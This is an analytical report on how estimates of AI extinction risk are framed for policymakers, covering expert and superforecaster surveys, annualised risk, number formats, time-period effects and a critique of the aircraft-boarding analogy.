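# Framings used to present modest probabilities of AI catastrophe to policymakers

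## What are the probabilities, and why do advocates reframe them?

Many people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) think it could kill everyone or permanently end human control over the future, and a good number of them have estimated the probability. Many of the best-known estimates lie between a fraction of one percent and about 25%. Estimates in this range are hard for a government official to act on. The official would know roughly what to do if advisers gave the chance as 99% or one in a billion. A 5% chance means the disaster probably won't happen, but it is also far higher than the risk a passenger would accept from an airline.

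Advocates of government action fear that officials will dismiss a low probability of AI catastrophe, so they restate it, for instance as the chance that an airliner crashes. Such a restatement is a framing device, a way of expressing a probability that changes how large or urgent it seems without changing the estimate. Framing devices matter most for modest probabilities, which here means estimates from a fraction of one percent to about 25%. These are low enough for an official to dismiss but high enough to matter. This report's running example is a 5% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, which is illustrative and not an endorsed estimate.

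Whether a 5% risk is a reason to act also depends on what the action costs and how far it would lower the probability. A measure that leaves the risk at 5% is worthless, however frightening the risk is. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) makes the case for mathematicians working on the problem by pointing out that if they could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. An expected value is the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability, here a world population of more than eight billion multiplied by one-thousandth.

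Officials also differ in how much risk they will accept to pursue other goals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) surveyed national security experts and found that a majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing global AI leadership.

### What kind of number it is

Every figure here is a subjective probability, meaning a degree of belief, because there are no past extinctions by AI to count the way an insurer counts car crashes. Such beliefs can still be well calibrated, meaning that about one in twenty of the events a forecaster gives a 5% chance will happen. But checking calibration takes many forecasts with known outcomes, which no one will ever have for extinction. Hinton, who offers a figure himself, calls such estimates a "wild guess" in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*,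 and Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, likens the practice to making up a number.

"P(doom)" is informal shorthand for a person's own probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios notes that some people use it to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Catastrophe is a broader category than extinction, covering events that kill a large share of humanity, which forecasters often set at 10% or more, or that permanently disempower it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that in a 2022 tournament, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 from all causes combined and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster (someone with a record of accurate predictions over short time horizons) gave 9% and 1%. An advocate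 who cites the chance of catastrophe instead of extinction can therefore present a number about three times as high using the experts' forecasts, or nine times as high using the superforecasters'.

### The range of estimates

The largest source of the "5%" figure is an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. The research group AI Impacts asked them to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to give probabilities for how the long run would then go for humanity. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a median probability of 5% and a mean of 9% for "extremely bad" outcomes, with human extinction given as the example.

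Each respondent also got one of three more direct questions, chosen at random. The broadest asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which was higher because a minority gave very high answers. Someone quoting this result to an official could therefore honestly say either "5%" or "16%". A second version specified that humans' inability to control AI would be the cause. Its median was higher, at 10%, even though losing control is only one of the ways in which AI could cause the outcome. This is probably because people answer in round numbers. The share who gave 10% or more was 47% for the broad question and 51% for the narrow one, and that four-point difference was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. The third version, which limited the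 period to a hundred years, had a median of 5%.

About 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part, which raises the suspicion that mainly the worried ones answered. Grace replies in *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of advanced AI produced the same median of 5%. This is a good answer to the charge that alarmed people drove the result, but it can't settle what the 85% who did not take part think. Strong self-selection produces a very different picture. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the audience of a Harvard event on the subject was asked a close variant of the broad question beforehand, the median answer fell in the 40–60% band.

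In the survey, 68% of the AI researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 48% of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. "Probably fine" is therefore a fair summary of what many of them believe. Advocates dispute the inference that nothing needs to be done.

Forecasters with a track record gave lower numbers. Grace and colleagues report that in the tournament held from June to October 2022, the median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters and 3% among the AI experts. The 95% confidence intervals, which express uncertainty about each group's median rather than each forecaster's own uncertainty, are 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters and 0.49% to 10% for the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that few participants changed their minds, although the organisers offered money for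 persuading others. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a follow-up in spring 2023, in which eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants worked through the disagreement together. The sceptics put the probability of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12% and the concerned group put it at 20%, under a broad definition that included very low human well-being.

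The newest expert estimates depend on how fast AI progresses. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a standing panel of experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years. The median estimate is 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. An official who wants a single number from this panel also has to judge which scenario to expect.

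Looser definitions of catastrophe produce larger numbers and much nearer dates. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to bring catastrophic outcomes by 2030, but a catastrophe could mean over a million deaths or over $100 billion in financial losses. Surveys of researchers' main worries or policy preferences don't measure how likely they think a catastrophe is. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only about 3% of AI researchers named existential risk when a University College London team asked what worried them most. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of respondents to another survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A researcher with a p(doom) of 5% could be among both the 97% who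 didn't name existential risk in the first survey and the majority in the second.

The most widely repeated figures come from individual leaders. During the public uproar of September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* collected those of Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer; Elon Musk; Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic; and Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team there.

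| Who | When | Outcome | Period | Estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 0.38% (median) | Grace and colleagues |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 3% (median) | Grace and colleagues |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Open-ended, or 100 years | 5% or 10% (medians) | Grace and colleagues |
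| Expert panel, slow AI progress | 2026 | AI-related deaths of over 10% of people | By 2100 | 2% (median) | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Expert panel, rapid AI progress | 2026 | AI-related deaths of over 10% of people | By 2100 | 10% (median) | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Hinton | Before September 2026 | Extinction | None reported | 10–20% | Axios |
| Musk | Before September 2026 | "Doom", undefined | None reported | Up to 20% | Axios |
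| Amodei | 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None reported | 25% | Axios |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | Extinction | Within a decade | Over 10% | Axios |

Amodei's figure is the highest in the table and covers the vaguest outcome. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, also puts the probability of extinction at 10% or more, which he finds "ridiculously high". Axios quotes outliers on both sides. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability of doom at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

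The running example uses the survey's 5%, but applies it to extinction alone and adds a deadline. This makes it a stronger claim than the median researcher's, and it doesn't closely match any of these rows.

### One scale for different periods

Hubinger's 10% covers ten years, and the running example's 5% covers the 74 years from 2026 to 2100. Setting 10 beside 5 misses most of the difference between them. Annualised risk puts both on one scale: it is the constant yearly probability that adds up to a given probability over a longer period. Write p for the total probability, n for the number of years and r for the yearly risk. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − r, and the chance of getting through all n years is (1 − r)^n. That has to equal 1 − p, so

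r = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)

For the running example, 0.95^(1/74) is about 0.99931, which leaves a yearly risk of about 0.07%, or 1 in 1,440. For 10% within a decade, 0.9^(1/10) is about 0.9895, and the yearly risk is about 1.05%, or 1 in 95. One headline figure is twice the other; the yearly risks differ by a factor of fifteen. The superforecasters' 0.38%, over the 78 years from 2022, comes to roughly 1 in 20,500 a year. (For small probabilities simple division does nearly as well: 5% over 74 years gives 1 in 1,480.)

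Annualising lets an official compare AI with hazards whose risks regulators already express per year, and it fits the length of a political career better than "by 2100" does. Over a four-year term, the running example amounts to about 1 in 360. But it assumes a constant annual risk, and few people who worry about AI think the danger in 2027 equals the danger in 2090. The 2026 expert panel's medians for rapid progress are 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, or around 0.2% a year between 2030 and 2050 and around 0.1% a year after that. An average over 74 years hides any such peak, and if the peak is near, the average understates the risk the present government faces.

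### Why people mishear a small chance of something enormous

Expected-value reasoning requires people to multiply how bad an outcome would be by how likely it is, and often they don't. Probability neglect means reacting to an outcome's severity, or dismissing the outcome as unlikely, without weighing its probability. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's 2002 article *Probability Neglect* concentrated on the first of these errors. When an outcome stirs strong emotion, he argued, people focus on how bad it would be and respond to a remote chance of it much as they would to a substantial one. On that account, a government under public pressure will overspend on vivid, improbable dangers.

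In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), the risk communication consultant Peter Sandman argues that people take "awful" as a reason for precautions and "unlikely" as a reason not to worry. The combination is emotionally unstable, so they fasten on one and ignore or dispute the other. Which one they pick depends mostly on what he calls outrage, meaning how upsetting the situation is apart from the harm it is likely to do. He compares two hazards. Hazard A causes 50 deaths a year, scattered around the country among people nobody has heard of. Hazard B threatens a single neighbourhood of 5,000 people, with a 10% chance of killing them all within ten years. Hazard B's expected toll is 500 deaths over the decade, or 50 a year, so a risk assessor scores the hazards as equal, but the public will probably accept A and will certainly not accept B.

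By this reasoning, extinction from AI should alarm people more than its probability warrants, because it is exotic, memorable and catastrophic. Sandman thinks this tendency has a limit. When a disaster is larger than anything people have seen or heard of, they infer that it must be extremely unlikely, and then treat it as impossible. An official who does this would treat the 1 in 20 chance in the running example as zero.

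Axios observes that inside an AI laboratory, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a reactor. Advocates who reframe the number are trying to get people who have heard it explained only as uncertainty, or not at all, to react as they would to a 10% risk from a plane.

The practice predates the current debate about AI. In 2016 the Global Priorities Project, a group concerned with threats to humanity, announced that a typical person was over five times likelier to die in an extinction event than in a car crash. As Sandman recounts, the comparison rested on a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from the Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change, and a yearly risk of death by car crash of 1 in 9,395, or about 0.01%. The arithmetic was correct, but the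 Stern Review had used 0.1% as an assumption in an economic model rather than as an estimate of the risk, and the group had to publish a correction. In the running example, the risk of 0.07% a year is about six and a half times the car-crash figure, but this comparison adds no evidence for the 5%.

Sandman also gives a reason to doubt that a more alarming number will always help. Some people shrug at extinction because it is too frightening to think about, and others because they think nothing can be done. Insisting that the risk is serious pushes the first group deeper into denial and has no effect on the second. Reframing suits people who are focused on the low probability and could still act.

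Advocates use four main devices to present these probabilities to policymakers. They ask policymakers to imagine boarding a plane with the same chance of crashing, an aircraft comparison they popularised with figures from the 2022 AI Impacts survey. They calculate expected deaths by multiplying the probability by the number of people who would die, which gives about 400 million in the running example. They compare the estimate with safety targets, the highest failure rates that regulators or designers accept, such as one per billion flight hours. They also use conditional scenarios, which describe what would follow if a stated condition held, sometimes without saying how probable the condition is.

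## Does the way a number is written change how large the risk seems?

An adviser who accepts the running example still has to decide how to write it. "5%", "1 in 20" and "5 in 100" express the same probability. So does "1 in 1,440 a year", if the yearly risk is constant. Experiments show that people react to these versions differently. The format usually has a moderate effect on people reading a number, but the way a question is asked can have an enormous effect on people who have to come up with one, as everyone who gave an estimate in this debate did.

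### Percentages and frequencies

*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), in its guidance for statisticians, asks readers whether they would rather take a treatment with a 5% chance of death or a 1 in 20 chance, and then what they would think if 5 in every 100 people who took it died. People generally see a risk as smaller when it is given as a percentage rather than an expected frequency, which is the number of people in a group who will suffer the outcome. On this evidence, "1 in 20" will worry an official somewhat more than "5%".

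In the best-known experiment on this question, Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor (2000) asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether they would discharge a psychiatric patient, Mr Jones, after reading another expert's assessment of him. Of those who read that 20 out of every 100 patients like him would commit an act of violence in the first several months after discharge, 41% refused to discharge him. Of those who instead read that patients like him had a 20% chance of doing so, 21% refused. The researchers proposed that "20 out of every 100" brings violent patients to mind, while "20%" suggests one person who will probably be fine.

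That explanation makes it doubtful that the result applies to extinction. A clinician has met many patients and can picture twenty violent ones among a hundred. There is only one future, so "5 in 100" would have to mean five out of a hundred imagined versions of this century. The phrase may not bring a vivid image to mind, and it makes a subjective probability look like a count of past cases.

The "1 in 20" version uses the 1-in-X format, which psychologists have studied separately. In 2011 Stefania Pighin and colleagues reported that people judged a medical risk as more likely, and worried about it more, when they read a ratio such as "1 in 12" than when they read the equivalent "10 in 120". Miroslav Sirota and colleagues (2014) ran five replications with larger samples, and three found no statistically significant effect. When they pooled their results with the original ones, the effect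 remained but was smaller than Pighin's team had estimated. The average ratings for the two formats differed by 0.42 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.54). An effect of that size matters across thousands of patients but would be hard to notice in a single meeting with a minister.

*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* reports that people see a frequency with a small numerator as less risky than an equivalent one with a larger numerator. On that finding, "1 in 20" should seem less risky than "50 in 1,000", but the 1-in-X effect predicts the opposite. An advocate therefore can't rely on either version to be more alarming. There is better evidence for the advantage of frequencies over percentages, though most of it concerns medical and clinical risks.

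The 1-in-X format also makes comparisons harder, because a larger X means a smaller risk. The superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI becomes 1 in 263, the tournament experts' 3% becomes 1 in 33, and the running example is 1 in 20. With a common denominator they are 38, 300 and 500 in 10,000, which are easier to compare. For this reason, the same guidance advises against comparing 1-in-X figures with different denominators. It also suggests giving a probability in more than one format, though it favours frequencies for probabilities below 1%, where percentages need decimals.

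How large a disagreement about risk looks depends on whether it is expressed in percentage points or as a ratio. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament initially put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.5%, and AI experts put it at 6%. Their final estimates were 0.38% and 3%. The gap fell by more than half, from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve, and Karger does not think that amounts to much convergence.

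### Asking people for the number

The largest effect comes from a survey of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside the tournament. It asked 912 college graduates to estimate the probability of the disasters that the experts and superforecasters were considering. When they answered in percentages, their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between the superforecasters' and the experts', and Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that his first thought was that the institute might as well have asked random people on the internet.

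In a follow-up, the institute first showed people from the same sample the probabilities of ten events, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of each catastrophe. The median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction by 2100 and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

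The first answer fell from 5%, or 1 in 20, to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. The second fell from 1 in 50 to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. Nobody had given the respondents new evidence about AI, yet the median answer went from a probability that would justify a large government programme to one that an official could reasonably ignore.

The 1-in-X format may not explain the whole change, because the follow-up also introduced the list of rare events. Being asked the same question again can also suggest to people that their first answer was wrong. To separate these causes, researchers would need to vary them independently. One group could see the rare events in percentages (0.0003% for lightning) and answer in percentages. Another could answer in the 1-in-X format after seeing only common events, such as a die landing on five or the roughly 1 in 100 lifetime risk of dying in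 a car accident.

The institute has tried part of this. Karger describes further work in which it cut the rarest events from the list, and several respondents chose the lowest number that remained. They seem to have meant "as unlikely as anything you've shown me", so the list determined the number they gave. The reference events are therefore a likely cause of the 600,000-fold drop, but we don't know how much of it they caused.

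The drop is compatible with the finding that 1-in-X makes a risk seem larger, because the survey reversed the task used in the medical experiments. The experiments gave readers a fixed probability, and their impression of it could vary. In the survey, people began with an impression and had to find a probability to match it. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may be content with "0.1%" but find "1 in 1,000" too high, and so pick a bigger X. This could account for some of the drop, but an effect of less than half a standard deviation on ratings is unlikely to explain a factor of several hundred thousand.

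Neither set of answers is a good guide to the real probability. A 1 in 15 million chance of extinction over 78 years, if it stayed constant, would give humanity an expected future of more than a billion years. That is longer than animals have existed, and the estimate is supposed to include nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as AI. The percentages, by contrast, are likely to be too high, because people tend to think of whole numbers, the smallest of which above zero is 1%, and hardly anyone would think to write 0.0000033%. Advocates and sceptics can therefore cite the same survey to say that the public puts the risk at 2% or at 1 in 30 million.

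Policymakers are no more used to probabilities of this size than the public is. Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked on a New York Times podcast for her probability that AI would cause human extinction. In his paraphrase, she said she had to be an optimist and then gave about 15%, which is three times the running example and five times the tournament experts' median. If an optimistic regulator gives 15%, an adviser can't assume that they both mean the same thing by "low".

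Reference events can also improve estimates. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that a person in the United States dies of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to his figure of about 1 in 50,000. The comparison helped because Rodriguez knew something relevant about both hazards, for example that allergies to stings are fairly common. Few people know anything that would help them judge whether extinction from AI is likelier than a given newborn becoming president. Karger cautions that he doesn't yet know whether reference events improve forecasts on average.

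### Would experts move as far?

As of Karger's September 2024 interview, the institute had not repeated the exercise with experts or superforecasters. There are reasons to expect a smaller shift in these groups. Many of the experts had settled views on AI before the tournament, and superforecasters have more practice with probabilities than the average graduate. Superforecasters also gave tiny answers even in the percentage format. Excluding answers of exactly zero, their highest estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times their lowest. But a shift much smaller than a factor of 600,000 could still be large. If the new format lowered the experts' estimate by a factor of only a thousand, their 3% would become about 1 in 33,000.

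The wording of a question can change AI researchers' forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes a survey that asked some researchers for the year by which an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having happened, and others for the chance that it would happen within 10, 25 or 50 years. Both versions ask about the same probability curve, so the two sets of answers should have been consistent, but they weren't for any of the prediction questions. The survey's designers averaged the two versions. The questions were about when AI would reach various abilities, so the results don't show how much wording would change researchers' estimates of extinction risk.

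The institute had already identified small probabilities as a weakness. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a plan written jointly with the institute, Morris (2023) explains that people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but give it too much weight once asked to think about it. If so, a survey about extinction may raise the estimates it is meant to measure. The plan proposed testing whether well-paid top forecasters could make consistent judgements about minute probabilities, and whether they were accurate in simulated worlds where researchers know the true answer. By the time of Karger's interview, a project led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov had collected forecasts from a few hundred people. Some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers than others, although Karger didn't know whether the difference would persist.

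Morris also sets out an argument for caution that some supporters of the precautionary principle have made. If forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, a government should treat a forecast of 0.000001% as though it were 0.001%, which is a thousand times higher. The argument works best if forecasters are as likely to err downward as upward, and they may not be. Someone with no feel for one in a hundred million could easily write 0.001% to mean "extremely unlikely", in which case the larger number is the one to distrust. The argument also concerns only the most sceptical forecasts, since someone who believes the running example's 5% doesn't need it.

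### Longer periods

A speaker can also make a risk look larger without changing the number's format, by adding the risk up over more years. In 1978 Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein tested this with seat belts, which most American drivers weren't wearing. A single car trip carried a risk of death of about 1 in 3.5 million and a risk of disabling injury of about 1 in 100,000. Over fifty years and some 40,000 trips, these risks rose to about 1 in 100 and 1 in 3. Of the people who saw the lifetime figures, 39% said they expected to wear seat belts more, compared with 10% of those who saw the figures for one trip. In the first group 78% supported a law requiring protection, compared with 54% in the second. The researchers collected these answers by questionnaire and did not observe whether anyone wore seat belts more often.

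Carmen Keller, Michael Siegrist and Heinz Gutscher (2006) found a similar effect with floods. People perceived more danger when they were given the probability of a flood over a longer period, such as 30 years, than over one year. A house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has a 26% chance of flooding at least once in 30 years. Their other experiments showed that personal experience of flooding and photographs of flooded houses also affected how people judged the risk, but nobody has comparable experience of human extinction.

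In *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (2020), Shereen Chaudhry, Michael Hand and Howard Kunreuther tested whether the effect fades once people have lived through a few years in which nothing went wrong. They ran six experiments in which participants' choices about protection had real financial consequences. The longer period still increased protection when people decided repeatedly and saw the outcome each time. With very long periods, however, people became less sensitive to how large the probability was, which weakened the effect. Moving the end date further away may therefore not keep increasing concern.

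The constant yearly risk behind the running example gives the following figures for different periods.

| Period | Percentage | 1-in-X |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.07% | 1 in 1,440 |
| A four-year term | 0.28% | 1 in 360 |
| Ten years | 0.7% | 1 in 145 |
| Thirty years | 2.1% | 1 in 49 |
| 2026 to 2100 | 5% | 1 in 20 |
| A thousand years | 50% | 1 in 2 |

All the rows follow from the same assumption, but which one is most informative depends on how long a measure's effects last. The lifetime figure suits seat belts because wearing one is a habit that protects a driver for fifty years, though a fair comparison would also count the trouble of fastening the belt 40,000 times. An official designing a treaty or regulator to last for decades likewise needs to know the risk over those decades. For a measure that will expire in four years, the relevant figure is 0.28%, unless the measure also changes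 what happens afterwards. It might well do so, since the next government can't undo the release of a dangerous system.

The last row only makes the risk seem larger. The running example contains no information about the years after 2100, and the 50% comes entirely from extending an assumed rate for another nine centuries. A campaigner who quoted the 50% would be treating that assumption as a forecast.

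A thousand-year figure can be informative if forecasters have thought about that whole period. Karger reports that in the institute's 2023 collaboration between sceptical and concerned forecasters, the organisers also asked about the next 1,000 years. The question covered a group of bad outcomes, including extinction and the loss of at least half the population combined with a large drop in well-being. The sceptics put the probability of such an outcome at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%.

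If the yearly risk were constant, the sceptics' 0.12% by 2100 would become about 1.5% over a thousand years, and the concerned group's 20% would become about 94%. Neither group's actual thousand-year estimate is close to these figures, though the comparison is rough because the outcomes are defined somewhat differently. The sceptics apparently think most of the danger lies after 2100, while the concerned group thinks much of it comes before. An official who hears only the figures for 2100 will conclude that one side sees a serious threat and the other sees almost none, when much of their disagreement is about how soon the threat will arrive.

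## Does the comparison with boarding an aircraft hold?

In the aircraft comparison, people imagine taking the risk themselves. Harari, Harris and Raskin made it famous in a March 2023 New York Times essay, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*. Harari is a historian, and Harris and Raskin founded the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns on the harm technology does to society. They asked readers whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who built it said it had a 10% chance of crashing and killing everyone inside. They wrote that in a 2022 survey, half of more than 700 leading researchers had put the chance of human extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, at 10% or more. They argued that technology companies were therefore in a race "to put all of humanity on that plane".

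The comparison reappeared in the autumn of 2026. *I don't want a ticket on AI Airlines!* (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2026), a reader's letter, asked who would accept a ticket for a plane with a "10%-plus chance" of crashing. On 30 November, *Would You Board a Plane With a 10% Chance of Crashing?* (BrooklynDad_Defiant!, 2026) put the question to newsletter readers, based on Hinton's estimate of 10–20%. The letter and the newsletter's headline both present the chance of a crash as a fact about the plane, whereas the 2023 essay presented the 10% as the opinion of half the engineers.

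Axios also changed which plane is at risk. In its version, Boeing's head of safety announces before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still doesn't know how to make it safe. This fits AI better, because people who give such estimates mostly worry about systems that nobody has built yet.

Other writers prefer a comparison with Russian roulette. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) cites Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023) and Stuart Russell (2024) as examples. One bullet in a six-chamber revolver gives a 17% chance of death, whereas the 5% in the running example would require twenty chambers. Roulette is also the harsher comparison, because a player who survives gains nothing, while an air passenger reaches a destination. Anyone who uses it is therefore assuming that advanced AI offers nothing worth a risk.

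Written out as an argument, the 2023 essay's opening runs roughly as follows:

1. Half of the people who build AI think it has at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction or something similarly bad.
2. When half the builders of a machine think that, everyone else should take the danger to be about that large.
3. Nobody would board a plane that dangerous.
4. Building more powerful AI at the current speed is like boarding the plane.
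5. So we should not build it at the current speed.

The conclusion concerns speed because Harari and colleagues asked world leaders to buy time, and did not call for a permanent ban.

### What the engineers said

For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. It received 738 responses, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17%. The median answer to the question about the probability of "extremely bad" long-run outcomes was 5%, and 48% of respondents gave 10% or more. AI Impacts asked this question again in 2023.

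Random subsets of respondents also got one of two direct questions about extinction or disempowerment, both of which AI Impacts reused in 2023. The median answer was 5% to the general question and 10% to the one about humans' inability to control AI. Harari and colleagues described the general question but reported a result that fits the one about control.

In Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt examined the data and found that 149 people had answered the general version of the question and 162 the version about control. She quotes a fact-check by the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, who counted 81 people who gave 10% or more. Weiss-Blatt considers it false to present those 81 people, some of them students, as half of a field with hundreds of thousands of members.

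The small sample makes the result imprecise, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. But AI Impacts chose at random which respondents saw the question, so 81 out of 162 is a fair estimate of what all the respondents would have said. Dividing 81 by all 738 respondents would give 11%, but that would treat people who never saw the question as if they had given a low answer. The 83% who didn't respond are a bigger problem than the small sample, because they weren't chosen at random.

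Grace, who led the survey, doubts that people alarmed about AI were much more likely to respond. In 2022 she sent invitations under different affiliations and logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about extinction. The choice made no systematic difference to response rates, though she concedes that this was not a careful experiment. Her main reply to critics who think the result depends on a few oddly worded questions is that several wordings gave similar medians, always 5% or 10%. This is a reasonable defence of the survey but a weaker defence of the essay, because the comparison uses 10%, and across all the wordings we can say only that half the respondents gave at least 5%.

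Other researchers object to the questions themselves. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, on the larger 2023 survey, quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who declined to take part. He doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis, and complained that some questions made them assume that machines will outperform people at everything, which not every researcher accepts. In 2022 that assumption was part of the question about "extremely bad" outcomes but not the two about extinction, so it can't explain the 10%. Tim van Erven, who took part and regretted it, objected that the questions did not specify how extinction would happen.

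Grace largely accepts this last point. She regards the answers as rough guesses, and notes that researchers disagree so widely that individual answers must be fairly inaccurate. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, goes further and suggests that a number typed into a survey may not represent anything the researcher believes. But Grace disagrees that people write "5%" when they mean something minuscule. She argues that someone whose real guess was one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%.

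She also notes as a limitation that the survey's questions covered disempowerment as well as extinction, and she suspects from respondents' written comments that literal extinction was only a small part of what they had in mind. This matters more for the aircraft comparison than for most uses of the survey, because everyone on the crashing plane dies, while some of the researchers who gave 10% may have been picturing a future in which people are alive but no longer in charge.

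### Why "half say at least 10%" is not "the risk is 10%"

Suppose 50 out of 100 engineers say the chance of a crash is 10% and the other 50 say it is zero, for an average of 5%. Now suppose 50 say 40% and the other 50 say 9%, for an average of 24.5%. In both cases, half the engineers put the risk at 10% or more. The headline gives the share of people at or above a threshold but leaves out how far each estimate is from that threshold.

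Respondents to the 2022 survey disagreed widely. A quarter gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 0%, while nearly half gave it 10% or more. The mean was 14%, almost three times the median, and neither figure should be mistaken for the actual risk. A passenger who can't tell which engineers know what they are talking about might reasonably settle on a number between the two, or on a much lower one if she thinks that people who predict disasters are usually wrong.

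If half the engineers said the chance of a fatal crash was 10% and the rest said zero, a passenger who trusted both groups equally would put her chance of death at 5%. She would stay off the plane at 10%, at 5% or even at 1%, as would most people. It is therefore inaccurate to turn "half say 10%" into "it is 10%", but correcting the error doesn't make the flight acceptable. The comparison depends much more on whether AI resembles a flight than on this error.

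### Guesses, passengers and the gate

The day after the essay appeared, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa called its opening "wildly misleading" on Twitter. Giansiracusa (2023) argued that flight safety rests on data and well-understood physics and mechanics, whereas the AI estimates are made-up numbers with nothing meaningful behind them. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, makes a similar complaint about Hubinger's "over 10%". She thinks the figure sounds scientific and so adds authority to a wild claim.

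This is a strong objection to the number but a weaker one to staying off the plane. Few passengers would be reassured if the engineers admitted that nobody had flown this model before, that they had no good theory of how it would behave in the air, and that their 10% was a guess. But a guess of 10% from a stranger at the gate who knew nothing about aircraft would be no reason to miss a flight. So it matters whether AI researchers know something relevant, even if they can't turn it into a reliable probability. Grace's modest case for listening to them is that many people had assumed nobody working in AI was worried, and the survey shows they were wrong. She adds that a government deciding whether to regulate a technology is already relying on someone's guess about it.

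Giansiracusa also pointed to a difference in motive. An airline gains nothing by telling customers that flying is dangerous, so they would believe an engineer who said it was. He thinks AI experts benefit from the impression that their technology is immensely powerful, and may deceive themselves into believing it. In September 2026, Axios reported that some people similarly read Hubinger's post as fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market flotation. This suspicion applies less well to the 2022 survey, which questioned people who had published conference papers.

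A passenger who dislikes the odds can refuse to board the plane, but nobody can opt out of the risk from AI. If AI causes human extinction, it will kill people who never used it, including those who campaigned against it. In this respect AI is worse than the flight, and Harari and colleagues account for the difference by describing companies as putting all of humanity on board.

The people making the decision may also have more to gain than the people it affects. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, models how much risk it is rational to accept when deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It finds that a risk of a few percent can surprisingly easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors should be willing to take even bigger risks. An official can therefore learn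 little from a company's willingness to board about whether the public should.

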